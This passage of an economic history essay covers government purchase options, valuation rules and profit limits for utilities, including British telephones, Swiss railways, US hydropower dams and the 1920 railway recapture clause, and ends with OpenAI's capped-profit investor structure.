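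Stanley agreed in 1905 to buy the plant when the licence ended, extending the agreement in force in London since 1901 to the whole country. The government had considered renewing the licence, but that would have left an essential service and a natural monopoly in private hands. It had also considered building a second telephone system and abandoning the first, but that would have been wasteful and would have given the company no reason to maintain its lines in the meantime.

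Under the agreement, the state paid what the plant was worth in place on the day of purchase. It paid nothing for goodwill, for past or future profits, or for the sale being compulsory. Parliament had already used this rule, known as "then value", for tramways. The company had little bargaining power because it could not legally carry on most of its business after 1911.

The state also got better service terms for the six years before the purchase, which Stanley listed in Hansard (1905). Customers of the company and of the Post Office could call each other without an extra charge. The company had to keep its rates between a maximum and a minimum, and could not favour one customer over another. If the company served an area badly, the Post Office could do the work itself.

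An MP named Lough thought the agreement rewarded the company for keeping bad equipment. The Postmaster General could refuse equipment that did not meet agreed specifications or did not suit the Post Office's system, but Lough wanted the Postmaster General's decision to be final. By 1911 the Post Office and the company were in court over what these grounds for refusal meant.

When Stanley was asked in March 1905 to estimate the price, he said it would depend on how well the company maintained its plant and how far the system grew, according to Hansard. A select committee heard that the price might be nine or ten million pounds. The company eventually claimed £20,924,700, and in January 1913 the Railway and Canal Commission, a court that dealt with transport disputes, awarded it £12,515,264. Investors had evidently expected more, because the company's stock fell from £130 to £109 on the news,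 according to the Rangitikei Advocate's *Telephone Transfer* (1913).

The Post Office appealed against two items in the valuation, and the company appealed against the whole award. Hansard (1913) records that both then withdrew their appeals in a settlement that cut the price to £12,470,264 and left the company to pay its own costs of £122,000. The final price was almost a quarter above the higher figure the committee had heard, but the company's system had grown since 1905 from about 250,000 telephones to 500,000. The agreement had already excluded most of the goodwill from the price, but the company and the court still differed by more than £8,000,000 on the value of used equipment.

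The purchase's effect on service is hard to judge. The number of telephones in the country, including the Post Office's own, had already tripled from 200,000 to 600,000 in the ten years before the purchase. The First World War began less than three years after it, so the Post Office's early record is a poor test of public ownership. The Post Office had at least been willing to invest. It had bought the company's long-distance lines for £450,000 in 1896 and spent nearly £5,000,000 extending them by 1911.

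### The Swiss and Japanese railways

Swiss railway concessions gave the federal government the right to buy the lines, usually at 25 times the average annual profit over ten years, with the cost of construction as a minimum. A judgment of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court sets out the terms for one of the main companies, the Central Railway. In 1889 and 1890 the company and the government agreed to combine its concessions for purchase, so that the state could buy the whole network on one date. The government had to give notice by 30 April 1898 to buy on 1 May 1903. If the company handed over its lines in less than fully satisfactory condition, the state could deduct a proportionate sum from the price.

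The Swiss government, called the Federal Council, then found that it could not work out what it would have to pay. It told parliament that a detailed study had shown how hard it was to get precise valuations. In November 1895 it proposed a law that would make companies keep separate accounts for each line and set out how to calculate the profit and capital on which the price depended. The companies objected, but the lower house passed the law by 70 votes to 20 and the upper house by 35 to 3, according to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums. Opponents forced a popular vote in 1896 and lost.

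Parliament still had to pass an Act to buy the railways, and opponents forced a vote on that too. On 20 February 1898, ten weeks before the notice deadline, voters approved it by 386,634 to 182,718, according to *History* by Swiss Federal Railways (SBB), which runs the network today. The Central Railway was operating trains for the government by January 1901, more than two years before the option date, because the two sides had agreed on an earlier sale. The Gotthard Railway came last, in 1909. Treaties with Italy and Germany had delayed its transfer, according to AlpTransit Portal's *Nationalisation of the Gotthard Railway Company*.

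Japan's government wanted to buy 32 railway companies by 1911. Ministers had learned the military value of railways from wars with China and Russia, according to Black's *A Short History of Transport in Japan*. The House of Peers, the upper house of parliament, cut the list to 17 and extended the deadline to 1915. The Act of 1906 set the price at 20 times annual profit, based on each company's average rate of profit over three recent years.

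The government expected to borrow at least 421 million yen for the purchase and eventually issued bonds worth 476 million, roughly twice the approximately 229 million the lines had cost to build. It planned to redeem the bonds from the railways' net profit of about 8 million yen a year, which would have taken about sixty years.

The purchase gave the state a near-monopoly of Japan's railways. A public corporation, Japanese National Railways, later took them over. It went bankrupt in 1987, and the government broke it up and privatised it. The bankruptcy came 81 years after the Act, with a world war in between, which is too long for the terms of 1906 to explain much of the failure. Lewis and Offer conclude from studies of many countries that public ownership did not make railways inefficient, so the British telegraphs may not be typical.

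### The American options that nobody used

The Post Roads Act of July 1866 let telegraph companies build lines across federal land, along post roads and over navigable rivers. In return, they had to give government messages priority, at rates that the Postmaster General set each year, and could not transfer their rights. After five years the United States could buy "all the telegraph lines, property and effects" of any or all of the companies. Five independent appraisers would set the price. The Postmaster General would choose two, the companies would choose two, and those four would choose the fifth. A company had to accept these terms in writing before using the rights. Congress kept the purchase clause when it consolidated the federal statutes in the 1870s, as U.S. Congress' *Telegraphs* shows, but it never used the power.

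The clause did not define "appraised value", so the appraisers would have had to decide whether to value only the poles and wires or the companies' future profits as well. For a profitable company, the two figures could be far apart. The option also covered only telegraphs. In an 1899 case recorded in U.S. Reports, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not apply to telephone companies. British courts had interpreted the Post Office's monopoly more broadly, which is why the British government could dictate terms to a telephone company and the American government could not.

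Massachusetts railroad charters of the 1830s usually let the state buy a line twenty years after it opened by repaying shareholders' capital plus a net profit of 10 per cent a year. On the natural reading, dividends already received counted towards the 10 per cent. If a shareholder had invested $100 and received 7 per cent a year for twenty years, the state would have owed the $100 plus the missing 3 per cent a year, or $160 in all. If the dividend had been 10 per cent, the state would have owed only $100.

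The most profitable lines would therefore have been the cheapest to buy, whereas the British formula of 1844 made them the most expensive. A high price cannot explain why Massachusetts never bought one.

### Whether an unused option disciplines a company

The British telegraph companies come closest to supporting the argument that a purchase option can keep a company's prices down and its service up without being used, but the state had no such option over them. While the government was considering buying them, they asked for permission to merge. In return, they offered to let Parliament set maximum charges and a limit on dividends, which they would exceed only if they also cut their charges. They were responding to a political campaign for a new law, and they cut their maintenance at the same time.

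The telephone company's concessions of 1905 are even weaker evidence, because the company made them after Stanley had let his option lapse. It accepted duties and a low price because its licence was about to end. A government that can decline to renew a licence has a stronger threat than one that must find the money to buy a business.

In the United States, telegraph companies had to give government messages priority whether or not the government meant to buy the companies. Any effect of the purchase clause on prices or service is hard to distinguish from the effect of the many bills for a government telegraph that came before Congress in the following decades, because a company that feared one of those bills would have behaved in much the same way without the clause.

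The claim that unused purchase options discipline companies is plausible but unproven. Better evidence would come from comparing prices, service and investment at companies subject to an option with those at similar companies that were not, but such evidence is missing for the British railways, the American telegraphs and the Massachusetts railroads. British railways authorised just before and just after the 1844 session would suit this comparison, though many companies came to own both kinds of line.

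The British telephone company's system doubled in size after 1905, even though the state had fixed a date to take it over. This counts against the claim that state control discouraged companies from expanding, although the company did not pay for all of that growth. By 1909 the Post Office was supplying some of the new plant and renting it to the company (Hansard, 1909). *Inventing telephone usage* (Kay, 2014) also disputes the usual view that government restrictions delayed the spread of the telephone in Britain, and argues that how people used it mattered more, but the study ends in 1893, before the purchase agreements.

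### Whether states lacked the money or the will

Money was less of an obstacle than it might seem. Governments borrowed to buy these businesses and expected the profits to cover the interest. Britain had to pay only a quarter of the telephone price in cash, and it could deduct from that quarter about £1,600,000 that customers had paid the company in advance. The US federal government ran budget surpluses through the 1870s and 1880s, so it could have afforded to buy telegraph lines.

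The size of the purchase did matter for Britain's railways, which at the four or five hundred million pounds William Galt cited in the 1860s would have cost at least 59 times Hartington's estimate for the telegraphs. But Switzerland bought its main network and Japan bought most of its private lines, so states could sometimes afford a national railway.

Political will better explains when states used their purchase options. In every purchase, a powerful group wanted the state to own the business. British newspapers and Chambers of Commerce campaigned for the telegraph purchase, which gave the newspapers cheap rates. Japanese ministers wanted the railways for the army, and two-thirds of Swiss voters supported their government's plan. In the United States, supporters of a government telegraph never won a majority in Congress.

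An obvious disadvantage to waiting also made purchase more likely. Scudamore told MPs that the telegraphs would cost £500,000 more if the state waited a year. The telephone licence was due to expire in 1911, and the Swiss government would lose its 1903 purchase date unless it gave notice by April 1898. The American, Massachusetts and 1844 options could be used from a set date and never expired, so a legislature lost nothing by leaving the decision to its successors. Stanley let a dated option lapse in 1904, but he could rely on the licence ending seven years later. These are only a few cases, and although a deadline would have forced Congress to vote, it would not have created a majority there.

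Preparation also made a difference. Unreliable accounts had hindered the use of Britain's 1844 option, as had lines that it only partly covered. Switzerland had similar problems but solved them before the deadline for giving notice, through its accounting law and by combining the Central Railway's concessions. Britain's Parliament had taken neither step in the 21 years before its first lines became eligible for purchase.

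## How the purchase price is set and what it does to investment

A purchase option affects a company before anyone uses it, because the owners can work out what they would receive. They have a reason to keep investing if the price will cover what they spend on the business, but otherwise they may do better to take the profits and let it run down. Legislatures have used four main price rules: a multiple of annual profit, the value of the physical works on the day of purchase ("then value"), the owner's net investment, and the market value of the whole business.

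### Four prices for one company

Suppose an electricity company built its works for £1,000,000 and has since recovered £350,000 of that from its earnings. Building the same works today would cost £1,200,000, but the existing works are worth a third less than that because of wear. The company makes £90,000 a year, and investors would pay 15 times that for the business.

| Price rule | Calculation | Price | Price if profit falls to £60,000 | Price if building costs rise by half |
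|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years' purchase | 25 × average annual profit | £2,250,000 | £1,500,000 | £2,250,000 |
| Market value | What investors would pay, here 15 × profit | £1,350,000 | £900,000 | £1,350,000 |
| Then value | Cost of building the works today, less wear | £800,000 | £800,000 | £1,200,000 |
| Net investment | Original cost, less sums recovered | £650,000 | £650,000 | £650,000 |

The highest price is about three and a half times the lowest, for the same works and the same customers.

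A profit multiple like the one in the 1844 Act rewards owners for profits from any source, whether good management, a growing town or a lack of competitors. The owners bear the risk of a slump in the years used to calculate average profit, and the state bears the risk of a slump after the sale. A fixed multiple also does not adjust for changes in interest rates. Paying 25 times profit matches the value of a lasting income when investors expect a 4 per cent return, so the price for £90,000 a year would be £2,250,000. If investors came to expect 8 per cent, that income would be worth only £1,125,000, and the state would not use its option. If they came to accept 2 per cent, it would be worth £4,500,000, and the state could buy it for half its value. The owners lose from this arrangement because only the state can choose whether the sale goes ahead.

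Market value moves with interest rates and the company's prospects. According to Hansard, Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, told the House of Lords in 1888 that a compulsory purchase of a going concern ought to bring its full value. Owners who expect full value have no reason to cut their spending. But the state then pays for any monopoly it has granted, and reserving its right in advance gains it little except the power to compel a sale. A share price is also a doubtful guide to value once investors expect a purchase, because nobody who expects the state to pay £30 a share will sell for £20. A legislature can appoint appraisers instead, as Congress did for telegraphs in 1866, but it has to tell them what to value.

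The UK Parliament chose a much harsher rule for tramways. Section 43 of the *Tramways Act 1870* let a local authority buy a private company's line 21 years after the company received its powers, and again every seven years after that. Each time, the authority had six months to give notice. It paid the value, at the time of sale, of the tramway and of the land, buildings and plant with which the company ran it, "exclusive of any allowance for past or future profits" and with no compensation for the sale being compulsory. If the two sides disagreed on the value, the Board of Trade appointed an engineer or other suitable person to settle it. In 1894 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that this wording excluded goodwill, the value of a running business above that of its physical assets.

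Under then value, the owners bear the risk that new technology will make their equipment obsolete, while the buyer bears the risk that construction costs will rise. The valuation can be disputed, as it was for the telephone company's plant. A council could also buy only the part of a line in its own district. Neighbouring councils could buy jointly, but if only one wanted to buy, the Act did not compensate the company for the damage to the part it kept.

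Congress based the purchase price of hydroelectric dams on the owner's net investment. The *Federal Water Power Act* (1920) let a new Federal Power Commission grant companies licences of up to 50 years to build dams on navigable rivers and federal land. When a licence expired, the United States could take over the dam if it had given two years' notice. *Dam Decommissioning at Relicensing* (1996) summarizes net investment as original cost plus improvements minus depreciation. The price could not exceed the property's fair value, and it excluded goodwill, expected revenue and the value of the licence itself. It could include land and water rights only up to their reasonable cost when the owner acquired them.

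The full definition was more favourable to owners than that summary suggests. Depreciation and other reserves reduced the price only if the owner had built them up from earnings above a fair return. After the first 20 years of operation, the owner had to put a share of that surplus into a special reserve. For example, suppose a dam cost $10,000,000 and the permitted return is 6 per cent, or $600,000 a year. If the dam earns $800,000 a year from the twenty-first year onwards and the licence assigns half of the surplus to the reserve, the reserve grows by $100,000 a year and reaches $3,000,000 over the remaining 30 years of the licence. The government could then take over the dam for $7,000,000, which is its original cost minus the reserve.

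The Act also dealt with the accounting problem with the 1844 railway option. Owners had to file a sworn statement of their costs after building a dam or adding to it, and to open their books to the commission, so nobody would have to reconstruct the figures fifty years later.

Owners still bore the risk of inflation. A dam built for $10,000,000 might cost $40,000,000 to replace by the end of its licence, but the owner would receive at most what it had spent. If the dam had instead lost its usefulness, the fair-value limit would reduce the price, because the government paid whichever figure was lower. Unlike under the Tramways Act, the owner could also claim "severance damages" if taking the dam damaged the rest of its electricity system. The government could condemn a dam before its licence expired, but then it owed just compensation, which might be much more.

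### Why owners stop investing as the date approaches

Suppose a company can spend £100 on winning new customers, who will bring in an extra £20 of profit a year. The owners want a return of 10 per cent, so £20 due in a year is worth £18.18 to them today, £20 due in two years is worth £16.53, and so on. If the state will buy the company in ten years and pay nothing for goodwill, the owners' ten payments are worth about £123 today, and the spending makes sense. With five years left, the payments are worth about £76. The break-even point comes a little over seven years before the purchase date. After that, the company will not spend the £100, even though the customers would be just as valuable to the next owner.

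Economists call this a hold-up problem. One party must invest money it cannot recover, and another can later take part of what that money produced. The first party expects this and invests less.

Owners stop making improvements with lower returns much earlier. If a £100 investment brings in only £12 a year, they need nearly 19 years to come out ahead. They would therefore make it only in the first two years under a 21-year option, but in the first 23 years under a 42-year option.

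The buyer pays something for equipment, but nothing for customers. Suppose a company can buy a £100 generator five years before the purchase date and earn £20 a year from it. Those earnings are worth £76 today. If the buyer will pay £60 for the generator as part of a working power station, that payment is worth £37 today, so the total is £113 and the company buys the generator. If the buyer will pay only £10 for scrap metal, the total is £82 and the company doesn't buy it. A "then value" price therefore favours spending on things an engineer can inspect over spending on customers, training or research. The effect would be larger for an AI developer than for a tramway, because an AI developer's value lies mostly in its research.

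British politicians discussed this problem in the 1888 debate on electricity companies. Hansard records the Earl of Crawford warning that owners would eventually be unable to justify investing fresh capital and "would have to starve the business". Lord Thurlow, who spoke for the companies, feared that they would "scamp" the work in their last years. The Earl of Camperdown opposed paying for goodwill but wanted the buyer to value the plant as it stood, ready for use, and not as "old iron".

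Lord Herschell, a former Lord Chancellor, also objected that companies expecting to lose part of their property would charge more in the meantime to recover the loss, so people living in 1888 would pay extra for their electric light to make it cheaper for the next generation. How much extra depends on the length of the term. A company that must recover £100 in 21 years, with a return of 10 per cent, needs £11.56 a year from its customers. Over 42 years it needs £10.19, barely more than the £10 it would need if it could keep the business for ever. At a 5 per cent return, the three figures are £7.80, £5.74 and £5, so even with the longer term customers pay noticeably more than they would if the company kept the business for ever.

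A longer term does not prevent neglect at the end. In the example, the company stops spending on customers about seven years before the purchase date, whether the term is 21 years or 42. According to Hansard, the physicist Lord Rayleigh told the Lords in 1886 that a longer term alone would not be enough if companies received nothing for goodwill or profit, because improvements and maintenance would still suffer in the last years.

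### Why a profit multiple causes the opposite problem

A price of 25 years' purchase gives the owners good reason to invest just before the sale, even in projects that would otherwise lose money. Suppose £100 spent three years before the purchase date raises annual profit by only £5. At a 10 per cent discount rate, that income would be worth £50 to an owner who kept it for ever, so the investment would not normally be made. But the extra £5 adds £125 to the price the state pays. Including the three years of extra profit before the sale, the investment is worth about £106 to the owners when they make it.

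Owners can also raise profits without investing, by putting up charges or delaying repairs, as the telegraph companies did before 1870. How much this adds to the purchase price depends on how many years of profit are averaged. An extra £1 of profit in the single year used to set the telegraph price added £20 to it. The same £1 would have added £8.33 under the 1844 Act, which averaged three years, and £2.50 under the usual Swiss railway formula, which averaged ten.

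Averaging profit over a longer period makes manipulation less worthwhile and gives customers more time to complain about high charges or bad service. It also makes the price slower to reflect real improvements. If a company had doubled its profit two years before a Swiss purchase, the price would have reflected only a fifth of the increase.

### The evidence from tramways

British councils made heavy use of their right to buy tramways. By the First World War they owned some 80 per cent of the lines, according to Lewis and Offer. The low price and the procedure both made buying easier. A council needed a month's notice, a special meeting with two-thirds of its members present, a majority vote and the approval of the Board of Trade, but not a new Act of Parliament, which the Treasury would have needed to buy a railway.

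The first purchase dates fell in the 1890s, when electric trams were ready to replace horse-drawn ones. Converting a line took a lot of new capital, and many companies had only a few years left to earn it back. Lewis and Offer conclude that the 21-year rule discouraged companies from reinvesting and that owners let their lines deteriorate, as the hold-up argument predicts.

Other countries gave tramway companies more time. French concessions typically lasted 40 years or more, and many American ones had no time limit. American cities adopted electric trams in the late 1880s, and Europe took about ten years to catch up. The British purchase rule cannot explain all of that delay, since France also lagged behind the United States despite its longer concessions. The American approach had drawbacks too, because permanent rights and corrupt city governments together created powerful local monopolies.

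Public ownership did not guarantee enough money for replacement either. British councils cut fares and improved working conditions, but Lewis and Offer report that fares did not cover depreciation. Buses had almost completely replaced trams in Britain by 1950, so many of the lines would have become obsolete under any owner.

### The Electric Lighting Acts of 1882 and 1888

The best-known test of a purchase clause was Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882, which let local authorities buy the electricity companies in their areas after 21 years without paying for goodwill. Joseph Chamberlain, who was responsible for the Act as President of the Board of Trade, had struggled with a private gas monopoly as mayor of Birmingham and wanted public control of the new industry.

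MPs had first agreed on 15 years, but by August 1882 Chamberlain had changed his mind, according to Hansard. He said 15 years had seemed enough for experiments with a single street or a few houses, but companies now seemed likely to build installations costing hundreds of thousands of pounds and would not risk so much for so short a time. The Lords had proposed 21 years, and Chamberlain secured a change that let companies and councils agree on a shorter period.

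Sir John Jenkins objected that a longer term could create monopolies like those of the gas companies. Another MP, Dillwyn, thought even 15 years was far too long, because the science of electric lighting was younger than that and a monopoly would hold back improvements. Opponents and supporters of the longer term also disagreed about what investors wanted. Jenkins believed that every company except Edison's had accepted 15 years, but Sir John Lubbock replied that the chairmen of the Hammond and Swan companies had both protested.

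Few new suppliers came forward after the first year. In 1886 the government proposed a term of 30 years, or 42 if the local authority agreed. According to Hansard, Lord Houghton, who introduced the bill, told the Lords that a company in Chelsea had offered to light the district if it could have the benefit of a new law. Parliament settled on 42 years in the 1888 Act, which also required buyers to value plant as ready for immediate working. Peers took goodwill out of the bill because Thurlow said it could not otherwise pass the Commons, and the companies accepted this in return for the longer term.

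The table shows how many provisional orders the Board of Trade granted. These were the usual form of permission to supply electricity.

| Years | Purchase right began after | Orders granted | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1883 | 21 years | 69 | 69 |
| 1884 to 1888 | 21 years | 5 | 1 |
| 1889 to 1894 | 42 years | 209 | 35 |
| 1895 to 1900 | 42 years | 351 | 59 |

Many people at the time blamed the 21-year clause for holding back British electricity, and some later writers have agreed. The increase after 1888 fits their view, as does the offer from Chelsea. The increase came even though the 1888 Act also made orders harder to get by requiring the local authority's consent.

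The purchase clause does not easily explain the fall between 1883 and 1884, because it was the same in both years. The economists William Kennedy and Robert Delargy blame the stock market instead. Electricity shares boomed in 1882 on unrealistic hopes, and the slump that followed left investors unwilling to put money into the industry for the rest of the decade. The business historian Leslie Hannah argues that 21 years would have seemed "an eternity to most investors". On this view, the early companies failed to grow because they had too few customers and had not yet found the right technology.

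Hannah's argument is convincing for investors who hoped for quick, high profits. In the earlier example, an investment earning 20 per cent a year paid for itself in just over seven years. The argument is less convincing for a power station expected to earn 12 per cent, which would have needed nearly all of the 21 years to pay for itself. Such stations became more important as the industry moved from experiments to large-scale supply.

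The figures do not show how much each cause mattered. An order gave permission to supply electricity, but was not evidence that anyone had built anything. Some orders went to local authorities, which had no reason to fear a purchase clause. The 1888 Act changed both the term and the valuation of plant, so even a perfect count of new power stations would not show which change had encouraged investors. The clause probably made a weak market worse, but the market had collapsed without any change in the clause.

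In London, the Board of Trade created a further difficulty by fixing a single purchase date. An MP complained in May 1895, in a question printed in Hansard, that the Board would grant new orders there only if the local authority could buy 42 years after August 1889. A company starting in 1895 therefore had about 36 years, and later ones would have fewer. A common date makes it easier to buy a whole network at once, as the Swiss government had found with the Central Railway, but the last companies to invest face the hold-up problem soonest after investing.

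### What American hydropower shows

The United States had trouble attracting investment in dams before it had a clear rule for what would happen to them. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Authority of FPC to License and Take Hydroelectric Projects* (1968) includes a history of the early permits by Lee White, chairman of the Federal Power Commission. In the 22 years after 1884, Congress authorised 34 power projects on navigable rivers. It usually set no time limit but kept the right to change or repeal the permission. Companies built only 15 of them. Congress added general conditions in 1906 and authorised another 20 projects, and companies built four. In 1910 it limited grants to 50 years without deciding what would happen to the property afterwards. Companies built two of the next 16 projects.

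The Act of 1920 set the takeover price at net investment, and by 1968 the United States had 270 licensed projects that the government could take over or relicense when their terms ended. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the first licence ran for 50 years and allowed a company to divert water above Niagara Falls. Growing demand for electricity also encouraged dam building after 1920, so the price rule does not explain all of it. But a 50-year term with a takeover price of net investment clearly did not deter investors altogether.

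As the first licences neared their end, White told Congress that many sites could produce more power, but that their owners were reluctant to pay for large improvements before they knew they would get a new licence. Their reluctance is surprising if they trusted the price rule. Suppose an owner spends $100 with five years left, earns $12 a year and then gets the $100 back. At a 10 per cent discount rate, the earnings and the repayment are worth about $108 today, so the improvement is still worth making. Owners may have doubted that the commission would count all their spending as net investment, or that the improved dam's fair value would be high enough to cover it. They may also have wanted to see the new licence conditions first. White was arguing for a bill to speed up relicensing, so he had a reason to stress the harm caused by delay.

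The old procedure risked delay. The commission believed that only Congress could decide on a takeover, and that it should not grant a new long licence until Congress had decided. Until then, the owner would receive one-year licences. Congress changed this in August 1968. Under the current law, the U.S. Code's *Right of Government to take over project works*, the regulator can relicense a dam unless it recommends a takeover itself. Another federal department that wants a takeover can ask for the new licence to be delayed for up to two years while it makes its case to Congress.

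If the regulator gives the new licence to a different company, that company must pay the old owner the same amount that the government would have paid. The law gives existing owners some protection, because the regulator cannot transfer a licence over small differences between competing applications. The regulator must also consider how well the existing owner has complied with its licence. An owner with a good record can therefore expect to keep its dam. This gives it a reason to maintain the works, which the purchase price alone might not do.

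Federal takeover seems to have played little part in practice. By March 1968 the commission had reported to Congress on three individual dams, in Missouri, California and Montana, and on a group of 22 smaller projects. It advised against takeover every time. The right of takeover does not cover dams owned by states or local governments, or those with a capacity of 2,000 horsepower or less (Code of Federal Regulations, *Work for Others*, 1978).

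More recent figures also show that fixed-term licences are usually renewed. The University of Oregon School of Law's *Removing Obstacles to Dam Removal in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Regulation* (2024) cites a government count of 121 projects relicensed between 2010 and 2022, against 68 orders ending licences. These figures do not count takeovers separately, so they don't rule out that the government has used its right to take over a project.

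Some old dams have negative value because removing them would cost more than they can earn. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which replaced the Federal Power Commission, claims the power to make an owner remove such a dam without compensation. Widerschein (2019), in *Flowing Water, Flowing Costs*, identifies the Edwards Dam as the first removed under this claimed power, in 1999, and notes that the legal questions remain unresolved. Owners removed 16 dams under the commission's authority between 2010 and 2022. None of the four price rules would have helped those owners, because a state with an option can decline to buy a liability.

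## Limits on prices and profits, from railways to AI companies

A government can limit a company's profits without having to pay for the company, and the limit applies every year, whereas a purchase option transfers ownership once. But a company can stay within the limit on paper while its owners take the money in some other form. Congress's most ambitious attempt to collect excess railway profits lasted from 1920 to 1933, and the government kept none of the money.

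### How companies escape a profit limit

Most profit limits are a percentage of a base, usually the money invested. If the base is $100 million and the limit is 8 per cent, the company may earn up to $8 million a year in profit. If it earns more, a regulator can lower its prices, as the Treasury could have done under the 10 per cent rule of 1844, or the state can take part of the excess. Either way, the company gains by making the base look bigger or the profit look smaller.

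The crudest way to evade a profit limit is to water the capital, which means issuing shares that nobody has fully paid for. Suppose the company above doubles its share capital by giving its shareholders another $100 million of shares for nothing. A limit of 8 per cent on share capital now allows $16 million of profit, or 16 per cent of the money shareholders put in. A law can instead base the limit on cash paid in, but somebody then has to verify the amount.

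Owners can also pad a company's costs by setting up a supplier, having the company overpay it, and taking their profit through the supplier. Union Pacific's leading shareholders did this in the 1860s while building the eastern part of the first American transcontinental railway. They owned the construction company, Crédit Mobilier, and had the railway pay it far more than the work cost. In 1836, James Morrison had warned the Commons about disguised profits of this kind.

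J. R. McCulloch, a leading economist of the time, described a less obvious problem in 1843. He wrote that a limit on dividends tempts a prosperous company into "subsidiary undertakings, though of doubtful utility and profit". According to Bailey, Gladstone finished reading McCulloch's book a week before he became President of the Board of Trade. Bailey sees the passage as an early grasp of what economists now call the Averch-Johnson effect, after a 1962 paper by Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson. The two ideas are close, but McCulloch's company is looking for somewhere to put cash it isn't allowed to pay out, while the company in the Averch-Johnson model invests too much because every extra dollar of capital raises the profit it is allowed to earn.

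Suppose a power company can raise money at 5 per cent a year and the regulator allows it to earn 8 per cent on its capital. It can meet the same demand with either of two plants.

| Per year, in $ million | Cheaper plant | Costlier plant |
|---|---|---|
| Capital invested (once) | 100 | 200 |
| Running costs | 10 | 7 |
| Cost of raising the capital, at 5 per cent | 5 | 10 |
| True cost | 15 | 17 |
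| Allowed return, at 8 per cent | 8 | 16 |
| What customers pay | 18 | 23 |
| Profit above the cost of capital | 3 | 6 |

The company prefers the more expensive plant because it doubles its profit. Customers pay $5 million a year more, of which $3 million goes to the owners and $2 million is wasted. This happens only if the company has enough market power to charge the higher price and the allowed return is higher than the cost of capital. If the regulator allowed only 4 per cent, the company would invest as little as it could.

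### The Pacific Railway Act of 1862

The U.S. Congress gave the transcontinental railway companies land and lent them government bonds under the Pacific Railway Act of July 1862. In return, Congress could reduce their fares "if unreasonable in amount" when the net earnings of the whole line exceeded 10 per cent of its cost. Unlike the British Treasury, it did not have to wait 21 years before reducing fares, or guarantee the companies their 10 per cent.

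The wording still favoured the companies. A line earning 12 per cent could argue that its fares were reasonable, and Congress would have had to show otherwise. The threshold was a percentage of the railway's cost, so the payments to Crédit Mobilier raised it as well as enriching the shareholders. If a line that cost $50 million was recorded at $90 million, it could earn $9 million a year instead of $5 million before Congress could act. Each company had to send the Treasury an annual report on its receipts, expenses, debts and paid-up stock, but only its own president had to swear to it.

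The same section also let Congress amend or repeal the whole Act, with "due regard" for the companies' rights. The 10 per cent test therefore mattered less than it appears to, since Congress could have changed the terms on other grounds.

### The recapture clause of 1920

The Transportation Act of 1920 had a different purpose. Congress wanted every railway in a region to charge the same rates, because if weak lines charged more, shippers would crowd onto the strong ones. But rates high enough to keep the weak lines running would give the strong ones very large profits. The Act therefore took back, or "recaptured", part of those profits.

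A fair return for 1920 and 1921 was 6 per cent of the value of a railway's property, including half a per cent that the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, chose to add. Half of any excess went to a fund the Commission could use to lend to railways that needed capital or to buy equipment to lease to them. The company put the other half into a reserve, which it could use only for interest, rent and dividends in years when it earned less than 6 per cent. Once the reserve reached 5 per cent of the value of its property, the company could spend its half of any further excess as it liked.

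A railway worth $10 million that earned $1 million a year, for example, would have had $400,000 in profit above the 6 per cent threshold. It would have paid $200,000 of that to the Commission and put $200,000 in reserve, filling the reserve in two and a half years. Because the company kept half of each extra dollar, it still had some reason to cut costs, which a complete ban on profits above 6 per cent would have removed.

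The Dayton-Goose Creek Railway, a small Texas line, challenged the clause over a bill of less than $28,000. Nineteen other railways, including the New York Central and the Union Pacific, filed briefs supporting it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the railway in 1924. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that people who invest in a business dedicated to public service can expect only a reasonable profit. He reasoned that the Commission could have cut the railway's rates in advance, and that taking the excess afterwards had much the same effect. In his view, the excess had never belonged to the company, which held it as a trustee for the United States. He added that the railway would still keep about 8 per cent.

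The company had argued that the Commission undervalued its property, and that its value should be based on expected profits. Taft dismissed this argument because the company had supplied the valuation itself. If he had accepted it, the clause could have raised very little money. When value depends on profits, a railway that doubles its profit also doubles the value against which its return is measured, so its rate of return does not change.

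A second case did more damage. The St. Louis & O'Fallon Railway argued that it and another line, the Manufacturers' Railway, were one business. Time explained that the Manufacturers' lack of profits would then have offset the O'Fallon's excess. The O'Fallon lost in the lower court, but in 1929 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Commission's order on the separate ground that the Commission had failed to consider the cost of rebuilding the railway at current prices.

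Counting rebuilding costs could make a large difference after a period of inflation. A railway that cost $10 million to build and earned $900,000 a year was making 9 per cent, and owed the fund $150,000. If the Commission instead valued it at a rebuilding cost of $20 million, the same railway was making 4.5 per cent and owed nothing. The Court did not say how much weight to give rebuilding costs, so every valuation was open to dispute.

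Congress abandoned recapture in June 1933. Its *Emergency Railroad Transportation Act, 1933* (1933) cancelled all outstanding claims, ended the pending cases, and ordered the Treasury to return the money in the fund, along with anything it had earned, to the railways that had paid it. Recapture therefore raised no lasting revenue in its thirteen years.

Besides the trouble with valuation, the railways as a whole never prospered as the plan had assumed. Their net operating income averaged $843 million a year from 1920 to 1932, according to the Interstate Commerce Commission's annual report for 1933, which is about 4.5 per cent of the $18.9 billion at which the Commission had valued them. Trucks were taking their most profitable freight. The Commission had called competition from road and water comparatively unimportant in 1931, but it withdrew that opinion two years later. By then the Chicago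 & Eastern Illinois, one of the nineteen railways that had gone to court to protect high earnings, was seeking reorganisation under the bankruptcy law.

A simpler scheme did better at helping weak lines. When the Commission allowed temporary freight surcharges in 1932, the railways pooled the proceeds in a corporation of their own. By the end of March 1933 it had taken in $75.4 million and lent out $73.7 million, mostly because nobody had to value a railway first. Contributions depended on receipts, which are much harder to dispute than a rate of return.

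### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 they had decided that donations would never pay for frontier models, so they created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) explains that investors could receive up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit, which controlled the subsidiary. The operating agreement put the nonprofit's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

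OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Someone who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. This limit was much looser than a railway's, since an investor receiving 10 per cent of the original stake each year would need a thousand years to reach it. The cap would apply only if the company became one of the most profitable investments in history.

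The limit was set so high because AI investors were more likely to lose everything than railway investors, who could expect to get something back. If an AI company has one chance in ten of succeeding, its backers need ten times their money from a success just to break even on average, and a limit of 6 per cent a year would drive them away. At one chance in a hundred, they need a hundred times their money.

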